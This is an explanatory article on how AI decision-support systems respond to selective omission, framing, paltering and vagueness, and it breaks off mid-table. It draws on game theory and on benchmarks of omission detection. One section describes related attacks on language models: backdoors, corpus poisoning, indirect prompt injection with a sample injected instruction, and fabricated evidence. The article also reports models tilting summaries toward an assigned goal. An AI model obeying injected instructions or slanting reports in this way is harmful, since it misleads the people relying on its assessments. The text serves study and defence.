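# How AI decision-support systems respond to selective omission, framing and strategic ambiguity

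## What it means to mislead a system through what it is told

An AI decision-support system is software that turns information into assessments or recommendations for a person or another program that has to make a decision. Banks use such systems to sort loan applications, hospitals use them to flag likely diagnoses, and purchasing departments use them to compare suppliers. Most recent ones are built around a language model, which is an AI system trained to continue and answer text. Training fixes the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to later input.

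A decision-support system's context is the material it receives for a particular decision, such as reports, search results and instructions. Someone without access to the system's weights can still write part of that context. A company can leave an accident out of its safety report, or describe it so vaguely that no reader could tell what happened, and every sentence in the report can still be true. Economists call the party that chooses what to communicate the sender, and the party that must decide based on it the receiver. Here the receiver may be a model, a person, or a person who relies on a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts deception among the sources of skewed data that can significantly affect the output of military decision-support systems.

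### From report to decision

Suppose a chemical company buys pressure valves, and its purchasing manager asks a decision-support system whether to renew the supplier's contract. (The case is invented.) The company holds a collection of documents: the supplier's own reports, audit certificates, customer complaints, trade press. Many systems don't hand the whole collection to the model. They search it first and pass on only what looks relevant, a design that engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. As Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, set it out, an encoder converts the question and every document into lists of numbers, and a similarity function scores how close each document lies to the question. The retriever keeps the *k* highest-scoring documents, and the language model writes an answer from them. In symbols:

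*y = F(q, R(q, D), P)*

Here *D* is the collection, *q* the manager's question, *R(q, D)* the *k* documents that the retriever kept, *P* the standing instructions, *F* the language model and *y* the answer. In the valve case, *y* might be a one-page summary ending in the word "renew", and the manager decides whether to act on it.

The supplier cannot change *F*, *R* or *P*, but it can write part of *D*, and this affects the later steps too. If only the supplier knows about a failure and does not report it, the failure never appears in *D*. The wording of the supplier's report affects its similarity score, so a report that uses the buyer's own phrases may push a terse incident log out of the top *k*. Any emphasis or vagueness in the report also becomes part of the input to the summary.

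The summarising step can also introduce slant. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 configurations of language models six facts about a decision, three favourable and three adverse, and asked for a short decision-support summary. One version of the prompt was neutral, and the other gave the model an institutional role and a goal, such as increasing enrolment. Across 160 scenarios, the goal hardly changed which facts the models included, but in every configuration it moved the favourable facts towards the front and tilted the wording towards the goal. The models here wrote the text rather than received it, so the result doesn't show how easily slanted text misleads them. It does apply to the valve supplier, who can get a slanted report just by asking a model for one that helps win the contract.

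### One safety record, told five ways

Here is the valve supplier's record, followed by four other things the supplier could truthfully send.

| Version | What the supplier sends |
| --- | --- |
| In full | We delivered 4,000 valves in three years. Twelve failed, nine of them in the past year, after we moved to a new plant. Two failures injured workers. An independent auditor passed the old plant; nobody has audited the new one. |
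| Failures left out | We delivered 4,000 valves in three years and moved to a new plant last year. |
| Reworded | 99.7 per cent of our 4,000 valves in three years have worked without failure, and an independent auditor passed our original plant. Of the twelve exceptions, nine came in the past year, after our move to a new plant, which has yet to have its first audit. Two involved injuries. |
| Made vague | A small number of valves performed outside expectations during a period of transition. |
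| Reply to "Any safety problems since the move?" | Our production has passed an independent audit. |

Leaving the failures out is selective omission, in which the sender drops relevant facts so that the remaining true ones mislead. *Half-truth* is an older name for much the same thing. *Beware of deception* (2023) defines it as a partly true statement that intentionally omits details that would significantly change its meaning. The paper's example is an announcement that electronic gadgets would be mandatory for a census, with no mention that the government would supply them.

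The reworded version omits nothing. Twelve failures in 4,000 is 0.3 per cent, so the 99.7 is correct, and a patient reader could rebuild the full record from it. This is framing, which presents the same facts in words, order or emphasis that favour one conclusion. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's experiment with gains and losses is the classic demonstration on people. The vague version, in which "a small number" could be two or two hundred, is strategic ambiguity. The sender leaves a gap and lets the receiver fill it with a meaning that suits the sender.

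The reply about the audit is an example of paltering, which in the broad sense means misleading someone with true statements. The audit happened, but at the old plant, before the period the buyer asked about. In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) define the term more narrowly as the *active* use of truthful statements to create a false impression, and distinguish it from lying by omission, which is passive. The two overlap, since a palterer nearly always leaves something out as well, but a palterer also offers a true statement in place of what is missing.

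Rogers and colleagues argue that an omission misleads only if its target already holds the mistaken belief or fails to ask. A system that summarises whatever the retriever returns doesn't query the supplier unless somebody builds that step in, so omission ought to mislead such a system more easily than it would an experienced buyer.

### How well true statements mislead people

But asking doesn't always help. In one experiment, Rogers and colleagues had 80 students each play the seller of a piece of land, facing a trained confederate who played the buyer. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing and more than $60 million for commercial development, and the buyer secretly planned to develop it commercially. The experimenters prompted the sellers to ask about this directly. Some buyers disclosed the plan, some lied about it, and some replied truthfully that they had only ever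 developed residential property before.

Ninety-two per cent of the sellers who heard the truth believed that the buyer planned commercial development, compared with 8 per cent of those who heard the palter and 3 per cent of those who heard the lie. The lowest price sellers would accept averaged $53.6 million after the truth, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie, and the last two figures do not differ significantly. Sellers also trusted the palterer as much as the honest buyer until the researchers revealed the plan. The exact figures deserve little weight because each group had fewer than 30 sellers and the buyer was scripted, but the gap between 92 and 8 per cent is too large to attribute to chance.

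Paltering also seems to be common. In a survey of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52 per cent told the same team that they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, while 21 per cent admitted to lying outright that often. The survey calls for caution because Francesca Gino, one of the paper's authors, has faced accusations of falsifying data in other work, which Gino denies. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a public record of who handled the paper's data, three of the four other authors state that Gino helped collect the survey data but not the data for any other study in the paper, including the land sale. The fourth answered "don't know".

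True statements can mislead even when nobody intends them to. Powell, Bian and Markman (2020), in *When intents to educate can misinform*, studied explanations from the American Diabetes Association's website, which they had no reason to think were written to deceive. One began by assuring readers that diabetes makes them no more likely to catch a cold or another illness, and only later mentioned that flu is more likely to turn serious in people with diabetes. In a test of 296 people's basic diabetes knowledge, reading the website's explanations cut the odds of a correct answer by a little under half compared with reading no explanation. The harm went away when the researchers reordered and trimmed the explanations, keeping the substance as far as they could. A decision-support system that filters only for malicious senders would therefore miss some misleading statements.

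### Information Manipulation Theory

A true sentence about an audit can produce a false belief about valves. The usual explanation starts from the philosopher Paul Grice, who observed that people in conversation expect each other to give enough information and no more (quantity), to say only what they have grounds to think true (quality), to be relevant (relation), and to be clear (manner). Listeners use these expectations to fill in what the speaker leaves unsaid. If a buyer asks about safety since the move and hears about an audit, the buyer assumes that the audit is relevant to the question.

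In 1992 the communication researcher Steven McCornack built Information Manipulation Theory on these four expectations. The theory holds that a message deceives when it breaks one or more of them and the listener doesn't notice. Zhao and Fu (2024), in *Linguistic indicators for predicting the veracity of online health rumors*, give the standard mapping for these hidden breaches: a breach of quality is falsification, a breach of quantity is omission, a breach of relation is evasion, and a breach of manner is equivocation.

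These expectations cover most of the valve case. Leaving out the failures breaches quantity, the vague version breaches manner, and the reply about the audit breaches relation and, to some extent, quantity. None breaches quality, which would take a false statement such as "no valve has failed". The reworded version is harder to classify. Powell and colleagues treat misplaced emphasis as a breach of relation and quantity, and putting the 99.7 per cent first perhaps counts as that. But "99.7 per cent worked" and "0.3 per cent failed" are equally true, relevant, complete and clear. Framing needs its own entry because it's hard to see which expectation a sender breaks by choosing one over the other.

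Another criticism of the theory, reported by Zhao and Fu, is that it neglects context and culture. McCornack has said that the original version is a framework for describing deceptive messages and not really a theory. A successor from 2014 makes testable predictions, and Morrison and colleagues published the first formal test of it in 2026. In the deceptive messages they collected, breaches of quality, meaning plain falsehoods, were more frequent than breaches of manner, which were more frequent than breaches of relation. The ranking they tested did not include omission, so the result doesn't show whether lying is more common than leaving things out.

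The four dimensions carry over to machines well enough as a vocabulary, and *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) already uses them to score text that language models write. It would not be surprising if models also filled gaps the way human listeners do, since they learned from text whose authors mostly kept to Grice's expectations, but only experiments can show whether they do.

### Where the boundary with other attacks lies

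Security researchers have studied several related attacks much more closely. Unlike the valve supplier, some attackers change the system itself. An attacker who can alter the weights or slip examples into the training data can plant a backdoor, which Tran and colleagues describe as behaviour that stays dormant until a particular trigger appears in a question or a retrieved document.

In corpus poisoning, a closer case, the attacker plants documents in the collection *D* to steer the model towards a chosen wrong answer, sometimes using passages that an algorithm has optimised to score well with the retriever. A supplier's slanted safety report also enters the system through *D*. But the buyer wants the report there and its contents are true, so a rule for removing planted or false documents would not remove it.

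In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in a document, and the model obeys it instead of treating the document only as information. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) separates this from attacks that work through information alone. For example, a web page that offers airline tickets for £100 and tells the model to ignore cheaper competitors contains an instruction, while a page that offers them at the same price and promises a 90 per cent refund after three days contains only a claim, which may be a lie. Defences that scan for commands would not catch the second page. Schlichtkrull tested 19 models from 2025 and earlier on 60 scenarios in which a search had returned a document of this second kind. Without protection, the models passed between 61.7 and 98.3 per cent of the attacks on to the user. Attacks by content include plain lies as well as biased and incomplete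 information, so these rates are weak evidence about omission or framing alone.

The last related practice is outright fabrication. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had several language models work together over multiple rounds to produce evidence that was persuasive, hard to falsify and wrong. Seven models had resisted blunt misinformation, but this evidence raised their belief scores for the false claims by an average of 93.0 per cent. The result concerns fabrication, and a model that accepts well-made false evidence may or may not accept a misleading arrangement of true statements.

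"Omission bias" is a preference for inaction, not a tendency to leave out facts. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) measure it in *OMIT the Action* with pairs of questions about, for instance, an injured deer. A biased model answers no both when asked whether to have a friend put the deer down and when asked whether to stop a friend who is about to do so, although the two answers lead to opposite outcomes for the deer.

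### What counts as success

A sender has succeeded in misleading a system if the decision changes although the relevant facts have not. For example, a supplier whose valves failed twelve times might reword the failure record before sending it. If the system recommends against renewing the contract when given the full record, but recommends renewal when given the reworded one, the wording changed the recommendation.

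This measure is harder to interpret when the sender omits information. A system that never received the failures cannot weigh them, and "renew" may be a sensible recommendation given what it had. The sender got the desired result, but the system did not necessarily reason badly. An experiment therefore also needs to test whether the system reached a conclusion that its evidence does not support. The statement "we delivered 4,000 valves" does not show how many failed. A summary that notes the absence of failure data passes this test even if the manager then renews, while a summary that credits the supplier with a clean safety record fails it. Counting only changed decisions measures the sender's power rather than the model's carelessness. Language models can also give different answers to identical input, so a single changed answer is weak evidence without repeated trials of both versions.

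### Why checking each statement is not enough

A fact-checker that tested the table one statement at a time would pass every statement, because the supplier did deliver 4,000 valves, 99.7 per cent of them worked, and the production passed an audit. Giannouris and colleagues point out that the standard benchmarks for factual accuracy mostly test whether a claim is false, unsupported or unverifiable, and a misleading selection of true claims is none of these.

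The vague version may never be checked. Automated fact-checking begins by choosing which claims to examine, and Schlichtkrull describes tools for this step that filter out claims too poorly stated to verify. They would probably filter out "A small number of valves performed outside expectations", which gives a sender who wants to avoid scrutiny a reason to be unclear.

Schlichtkrull nonetheless proposes a fuller form of fact-checking as the main defence, in which the system looks for outside evidence and investigates the source. This would help when the system can find the missing facts elsewhere, such as in a customer's complaint about a burst valve, but much less when only the supplier knows them.

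Some researchers now try to detect the omission itself. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a detector designed to write out the missing fact, using related reports as a guide. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) sorts the omissions its model found in news into eight types, among them severity omission (playing down a risk) and comparative omission (leaving out the figures that would allow a comparison). It also found that one type, the simplifying of complex issues, was more common in real news than in fake. Even honest summaries leave things out, so a checker can't treat an omission as proof of deceit. It needs at least a rough model of what a complete record of that kind would contain. In the valve case, a safety record should include a failure count.

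## What game theory predicts about withheld and vague information

A buyer who knows that valve makers count valve failures can learn something from a safety report that gives no count, because the supplier would probably have printed a low number. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can be used to work out how far this reasoning holds. Game theorists treat the supplier as a sender and the buyer as a receiver, and look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither could do better by changing only their own. The result depends mostly on whether the receiver can check what the sender says. If the receiver can, the sender may conceal things but cannot lie, and under some strong assumptions concealment doesn't work either.

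### How silence unravels

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller whose boxes can each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box. Buyers can count them after the sale at no cost, so the seller cannot use a false label. But the seller may print "at least three apples", or print nothing.

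Suppose buyers first assume that an unlabelled box holds an average number of apples, say 50. Any seller with more than 50 then loses money by leaving the box unlabelled, and so prints the number. Unlabelled boxes now hold 50 apples or fewer, about 25 on average, so sellers with more than 25 start to print labels too. The average keeps dropping until only the seller of an empty box has nothing to gain from a label, a process economists call unravelling. Buyers who think this through assume that an unlabelled box is empty. They also read "at least six" as exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven.

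Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a more general version, in which a salesman has *N* pieces of data about a product and may conceal any of them but may not misreport. The salesman will never choose a report that leaves the buyer's estimate of quality lower than full disclosure would, so the estimate is never too low. A buyer who draws correct inferences is also right on average, so the estimate can't be too high either. The salesman's report therefore conceals nothing that matters to the purchase. In this equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is as bad as it could be, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism."

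Grossman stresses that buyers infer the quality from what the seller stands to gain. They don't need any experience of the seller, so the argument covers a purchasing department that deals with a supplier once. The argument also implies that a law compelling sellers to disclose would add nothing to a law against lying, as long as disclosure and checking are free.

Taken literally, the result implies that a buyer told only "we delivered 4,000 valves in three years" would have to assume that all 4,000 had failed, so a supplier with twelve failures would promptly disclose that number. Real buyers don't reason this way, and they would often be wrong if they did.

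### Where the argument breaks down

Unravelling requires the receiver to know that the sender has something to disclose. Milgrom points out that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and suggests dropping this assumption by making *N* random and impossible to check. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, summarises several later models that do much the same, beginning with one by Dye from 1985. Their common theme is that unravelling fails when the receiver is unsure how much evidence exists and the sender cannot prove a lack of it.

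A small calculation in the spirit of Dye's model shows why. Let quality be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and suppose that half of all senders hold a certificate proving their quality while the other half hold nothing. A silent sender may be hiding a bad certificate or may simply not have one. If senders with certificates stay silent whenever their quality is below some level *x*, the receiver's estimate after silence is an average over both groups. A sender whose quality is exactly *x* must be indifferent between showing the certificate and hiding it, so that average has to equal *x*:

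*x* = (1 + *x*²) / (2 + 2*x*)

The solution is about 0.41. Every sender with a certificate below 0.41 hides it, and the receiver treats all silent senders as if they were worth 0.41. Senders with bad certificates benefit from silence because the receiver cannot distinguish them from senders who have no certificate. If nine in ten senders hold certificates, the threshold drops to about 0.24, and it reaches zero (full unravelling) only when every sender holds one.

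Jiang's example is a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors. Investors don't know when trading began, so the manager can cut off a bad early stretch and show only the later weeks. Some suspicion always remains, because however long the record is, a longer one might exist. Jiang also finds that managers sometimes disclose early losses they could have cut, so a record that includes some losses may still be incomplete. The sender has even more freedom in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), where the receiver does not know the size of the dataset and the sender may drop any observations. By choosing which ones to drop, the sender can make the remainder imitate any distribution.

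Unravelling can also fail because the receiver has too few choices. Grossman's buyers can offer a slightly higher price for each extra apple, which gives every seller a reason to stand out from the sellers just below. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies receivers who cannot adjust so finely. In one example, quality is again uniform between 0 and 1, the buyer takes a product with an add-on only if its expected quality is at least 0.75, and the seller profits only from that sale. Every seller above 0.5 sends the same true message, "quality is at least 0.5". Their average quality is 0.75, so the buyer buys. A seller at 0.9 gains nothing by proving its quality, since the sale is already certain, and a seller at 0.55 would lose the sale by doing so. The seller makes the sale half the time, compared with a quarter of the time under full disclosure.

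A purchasing system that can answer only "renew" or "do not renew" is in this buyer's position. A system that had to propose a price would put more pressure on the supplier to be exact. Shishkin and colleagues note that the same game also has a fully revealing equilibrium, in which the buyer reads "at least 0.5" as 0.5 and refuses. Both outcomes are consistent with rational play, so the theory doesn't predict which will occur.

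*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists other obstacles to full disclosure: disclosing may have a cost, and receivers may be naive. It adds cases in which the sender doesn't want to be fully known. For example, a shopper who revealed how much a product is worth to them would face a higher price.

### Three passes out of ten

A product-testing example shows how wrong a naive receiver can be. A product is either good and passes each test with probability 0.8, or bad and passes each with probability 0.4. The receiver initially thinks the two are equally likely. The sender runs ten tests and shows the receiver three passes.

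Suppose the receiver starts with even odds that the product is good or bad, and let *r* be the probability of the observed evidence if the product is good divided by its probability if the product is bad. By Bayes' rule, the receiver's belief that the product is good is then *r*/(1 + *r*). But what counts as the observed evidence depends on how the receiver thinks the three passes were chosen.

| What the receiver assumes | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Belief in "good" |
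| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| These three tests are all there is | 0.512 | 0.064 | 0.89 |
| The sender picked three passes from ten results, and the other seven could be anything | 0.9999 | 0.833 | 0.55 |
| The sender would have shown every pass, so the other seven failed | 0.0008 | 0.215 | 0.004 |

In the first row, the receiver compares the probability of three passes for a good product (0.8³) with that for a bad one (0.4³) and gets a ratio of 8. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) calls this the naive belief, because the receiver assumes the sender has disclosed every result. In the second row, the receiver knows only that at least three of ten tests passed. This happens 83 per cent of the time with a bad product, so it is almost no evidence that the product is good. In the third row, the evidence is exactly three passes and seven failures, which is about 270 times more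 probable with a bad product than with a good one.

The receivers in the last two rows both know that the sender ran ten tests, but they differ over whether the sender could have shown more. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can take in only *k* of the *N* observations, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the *k* best. If there was room for only three results, any sender with at least three passes would show three passes, so 0.55 is correct. If there was room for all ten, the sender's silence about the other seven is strong evidence that they failed. A decision-support system that can read only a limited number of documents is a little like Milgrom's buyer, except that the system's retriever, not the supplier, makes the final selection.

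Now suppose that the receiver doesn't know how many tests there were, and thinks three and ten equally likely regardless of the product's quality. If senders always showed every pass, a receiver who saw three would put the probability that the product is good at 0.65, because there may have been only three tests. But a sender with six passes out of ten would do better to show only three, since showing all six reveals that there were ten tests and leaves the probability at 0.44, so showing every pass is no longer an equilibrium. A receiver who allows for this will put the probability below 0.65 after seeing three passes, but still far above 0.004.

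Too much suspicion is also a mistake. If a sender ran only three tests and passed them all, 0.89 is the right estimate, and a receiver who always assumed seven hidden failures would reject many good products. The right amount of scepticism depends on facts about the sender that the receiver can't learn from the three passes.

### Why a biased sender is credible only when vague

The sender of the valve report might also write "our quality is high", which nobody can check. Economists call this cheap talk. In cheap talk, unlike in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, the sender can choose from the same messages whatever the truth is (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4* of a game theory course at MIT). For example, a seller with an empty box can say it holds a hundred apples.

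Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much a sender can convey when its interests partly differ from the receiver's. In the standard example, the sender observes a state *θ*, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and sends a message. The receiver then picks a number *a*. The receiver's loss is (*a* − *θ*)², so the receiver wants *a* to equal *θ*. The sender's loss is (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², so the sender wants *a* to exceed *θ* by the bias *b*, set here at 0.12.

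Exact reports can't survive here. If the receiver believed them, a sender who saw 0.50 would report 0.62 and get precisely the action it wanted. A receiver who expected this would subtract 0.12, and the sender would then want to add 0.24. Sobel and Crawford showed that in every equilibrium the sender reports, in effect, only which of several intervals the state lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it; the theorem stands.)

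With two intervals, "low" and "high", the boundary *t* follows from a few steps.

1. A receiver who hears "low" knows only that the state is between 0 and *t*, and does best by choosing the midpoint, *t*/2. After "high" the best choice is (1 + *t*)/2.
2. A sender whose state is exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two messages. Otherwise senders just on one side of the boundary would switch.
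3. That sender's favourite action is *t* + *b*, and because the loss is a square, indifference means that this favourite lies exactly halfway between the two actions: *t* + *b* = ½ [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2] = *t*/2 + ¼.
4. Solving for the boundary gives *t* = ½ − 2*b*, which is 0.26 when *b* = 0.12. The receiver acts at 0.13 after "low" and at 0.63 after "high".

The sender at the boundary wants the receiver to choose 0.38, which is 0.25 away from both actions, 0.13 and 0.63. A sender at 0.20 wants 0.32. It wants to look better than it is, but it prefers to say "low" because 0.63 would overshoot by too much, so the receiver can believe the message. If messages were more precise, the actions would be closer together and the sender would again be tempted to exaggerate.

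Three intervals are impossible at this bias. The same indifference condition makes each interval longer than the one before it by 4*b*, here 0.48, so the second and third together would exceed the whole range. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the maximum number of intervals for other biases: seven at 0.01, four at 0.04 and three at 0.08. At a bias of 0.25 or more, *t* would be zero or less and the sender can convey nothing. With two intervals, "low" narrows the state down to about a quarter of the range and "high" to only three quarters, so an upwardly biased sender is more informative when it reports a low state.

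Vagueness leaves both sides worse off than exact, credible reporting would. At a bias of 0.12, the receiver's average loss is 0.035, compared with 0.083 if it heard nothing and zero if it knew the state. The sender's average loss is 0.050, but it would be only 0.014 if the sender could commit to reporting the exact state and so be believed.

In this model, a rational receiver loses information to a vague sender but doesn't form a systematically false impression. The receiver who hears "high" acts at 0.63 and is right on average. Strategic ambiguity, such as the valve supplier's "a small number", misleads only a receiver who reads more into the words than they support.

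The valve supplier's case is worse than the example, because the supplier wants the contract renewed whatever the state of its valves. Wolitzky notes that when a sender always prefers the same one of two actions, no equilibrium conveys any information, so the buyer should ignore "our quality is high". Wolitzky adds, however, that a seller with two goods who wants to sell either one can credibly say which is better, because the seller has no reason to lie about that. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Grossman writes that a seller can also guarantee the product against breakdown, and that buyers can reasonably conclude that a seller who offers less than a full guarantee is trying to mislead them.

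Even where informative equilibria exist, there is also an equilibrium in which the sender's messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Crawford and Sobel argued for focusing on the most informative equilibrium, and later work gave that choice some formal support, but the figure of 0.26 still depends on it.

### What experiments can test

These predictions assume a suitably sceptical receiver, and there is mixed evidence on whether people are that sceptical. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) had people play a game in which senders chose verifiable evidence from a larger pool, and the results confirmed the theory's main qualitative predictions. But in the laboratory experiment in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, receivers were less sceptical about undisclosed attributes than senders expected. When senders could disclose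 two attributes instead of one, they revealed more bad news, but receivers didn't become any more sceptical about what was still missing.

The equations can't settle the matter for language models either. Models may also depart from the theory as senders. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that they reveal far more than they would in equilibrium. As a receiver, a model might reason well and still fail because it lacks information about the sender. Scepticism requires knowing who is speaking, what they want and what information they probably have, and a retrieval system that supplies only bare passages may have removed all three. An experiment should therefore test the same message with and without this information.

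*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) compares how models treat missing support by default with how they treat it when the prompt states the rule for interpreting it. *Verification Required* (2026) has one language model try to persuade another in a game where checking claims lowers the receiver's payoff, making each claim lowers the sender's payoff, and detected lies are punished. These rules make omission a more attractive way to mislead than lying.

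The models above yield several predictions that an experiment could check:

- A receiver shown three passes should be near 0.89 if the context establishes that there were only three tests, near 0.55 if the sender had ten results and room for three, and near zero if the sender was free to show every pass. A receiver that stays at 0.89 throughout is taking the evidence at face value. One that is near zero throughout is merely suspicious.
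- Silence should count against a sender more heavily when the receiver knows that the sender has the missing figure. A valve maker that is legally required to log failures should lose more by omitting the count than one that may never have kept a log.
- A receiver that sets a price should read a checkable but loose claim, such as "at least 99 per cent of our valves worked", as meaning little more than 99 per cent.
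- The same uncheckable praise should move the receiver less when it comes from the supplier than when it comes from an inspector with no stake in the contract, and hardly at all when the receiver knows that the supplier would say it in any case.

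## Experiments on missing information

A buyer can hold a missing failure count against the supplier only after noticing that it is missing. This is easier if the buyer has the supplier's full log to compare with the report. With only the report, the buyer has to know what a safety report normally contains. To conclude that the supplier left the count out on purpose, the buyer must also consider what the supplier stands to gain. Researchers have mostly tested whether language models can find omissions by comparing two texts. They have done less work on whether models notice omissions in a single text, and almost none on whether models suspect a motive.

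### Finding the missing lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the easiest version of the task in *AbsenceBench*. They deleted roughly a tenth of a document's lines, gave a model both versions and asked it to list what was missing. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). For poems, the prompt presents the shorter text as a student's attempt to recite the poem from memory. The benchmark has 4,302 items, and the two versions together average about 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

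Answers receive an F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of the listed lines that really were missing) with recall *R* (the share of the missing lines that the model listed):

*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

A model that copied out the whole original would have perfect recall but a precision of one tenth, and would score about 18 out of 100. Fu and colleagues tested 14 models, two of them both with and without reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Half of the results are below.

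| Model | Average | Code changes | Poems | Numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 71.2 | 30.9 | 87.3 | 95.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6 | 26.2 | 79.3 | 85.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 69.6 | 40.0 | 72.7 | 96.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9 | 35.7 | 73.5 | 91.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 39.4 | 38.4 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with reasoning | 30.4 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 29.5 |
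| Mixtral-8x7B | 14.7 | 17.3 | 4.9 | 21.9 |

These results are poor, because a short program could get every item right. Reasoning raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, but reasoning models often wrote several times as much text as the document contained, perhaps because they were rebuilding it line by line.

The models did much better with inserted lines than with deleted ones. When the researchers inserted text from a Harry Potter dataset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99.5 on the poems and at least 86.2 on the code. On deletions, they scored between 30 and 74 on the poems and between 29 and 36 on the code. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a line of Harry Potter in the middle of a poem looks odd even to a reader who never compares the two versions. Inserting lines in the poet's own style would have been a better control.

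Fu and colleagues also varied the share of deleted lines between zero and a half, and found that models did worse when *fewer* lines were missing, especially in the poems and number sequences. They attribute this to heavy deletion tending to remove several lines in a row. Once a model has found the start of such a gap, it can keep copying from the original until it reaches a line that survived, but it has to find each scattered single deletion separately. Part of the pattern may come from the scoring, because copying out the whole original scores 18 when a tenth of the lines are missing but 67 when half are. A model that lists too many lines therefore looks better as deletions increase. Either way, when a sender removes one damaging line from a long report, the omission is hard for a model to detect.

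It is unclear how the strongest models of 2026 would do on AbsenceBench. In June 2026 the project's website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still had 71.2 as its top score and listed no newer models. Models that write and run code could probably do much better. In one aggregator's listing, Wizwand's *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 98.6 on the poems and 100 on the numbers when it writes and runs code, but only 44.7 on the code changes. The table therefore describes models of mid-2025 and is not a reliable guide to the state of the art. Fu and colleagues also note that even a perfect score would not show that a model handles omissions well, since the test covers only literal deletions, with the original supplied for comparison.

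### Does attention have nothing to hold on to?

Fu and colleagues suspect that the trouble lies in the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer relies on a mechanism called attention. At each position in the text, the model computes a list of numbers called a query, *q*, and compares it with another list called a key, *k*, at every position it can see. The weight that it gives to position *j* is

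*wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)*

where *d* is the length of the lists and the sum in the denominator runs over all the visible positions. The larger the weight, the more the information at position *j* affects what the model does next. A deleted line has no position in the shortened text and therefore no key, so no query can match it.

The omitted line still has a key in the original, which the model is also given. To detect the omission, the model has to look for each line's match in the shortened version and register when the search fails. But attention weights always add up to one, so a search that finds no match still returns a mixture of whatever else is there. That seems a plausible reason why absence is harder to register than presence, although it simplifies what happens in a network with many layers.

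To test the idea, Fu and colleagues put a visible marker wherever they had deleted something. When the marker read "missing line", Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. A row of ten underscores also raised scores, but by less. Claude gained most on the code changes, where its score rose from 35.7 to 64.9, while the other two models gained most on the poems.

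These results fit the hypothesis but do little to favor it over other explanations. A marker gives the model's attention something to attend to, but it also shows where text is missing, which would make the task easier under almost any theory. If the result carries over to decision support, a report with blacked-out passages gives a model more evidence that something is missing than a report that someone has shortened without marking the cuts.

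### Clinical notes with a fact removed

Real summaries usually omit much more than a few lines of their source. An AI scribe, for example, turns a conversation between a doctor and a patient into a clinical note and rightly leaves out much of what was said. Hospitals and vendors often check these notes with a judge model, a language model that grades text, which reads the transcript and the note and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these judges notice when an important fact is missing. In the three audits by human reviewers that the paper cites, omissions made up 54 to 86 per cent of all errors in scribes' notes.

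The researchers could not simply treat notes by clinicians as correct, because all 98 that they audited differed materially from their own transcripts. They built clean notes as follows:

1. A model extracted the facts from each transcript without seeing the note, and three other models criticised the resulting list.
2. The researchers used the list to repair the clinician's note.
3. They then made a damaged twin of the repaired note by removing one fact, or by adding or altering one.
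4. A panel of models checked that the fact was really gone and that the note still read naturally.

Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed the panel. The final evaluation used 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered fact, and 112 clean ones.

The eight judge designs all used the same GPT-family model without reasoning, but they differed in three ways. The researchers asked the judge to check either faithfulness alone (whether the transcript supports everything in the note) or completeness as well. The judge either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked it once or combined eight answers. The measure below is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the damaged note lower than the clean version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would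 give 0.5.

| The judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered fact | Omitted fact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness | yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Faithfulness | yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Faithfulness | score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Faithfulness | score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Faithfulness and completeness | yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
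| Faithfulness and completeness | score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
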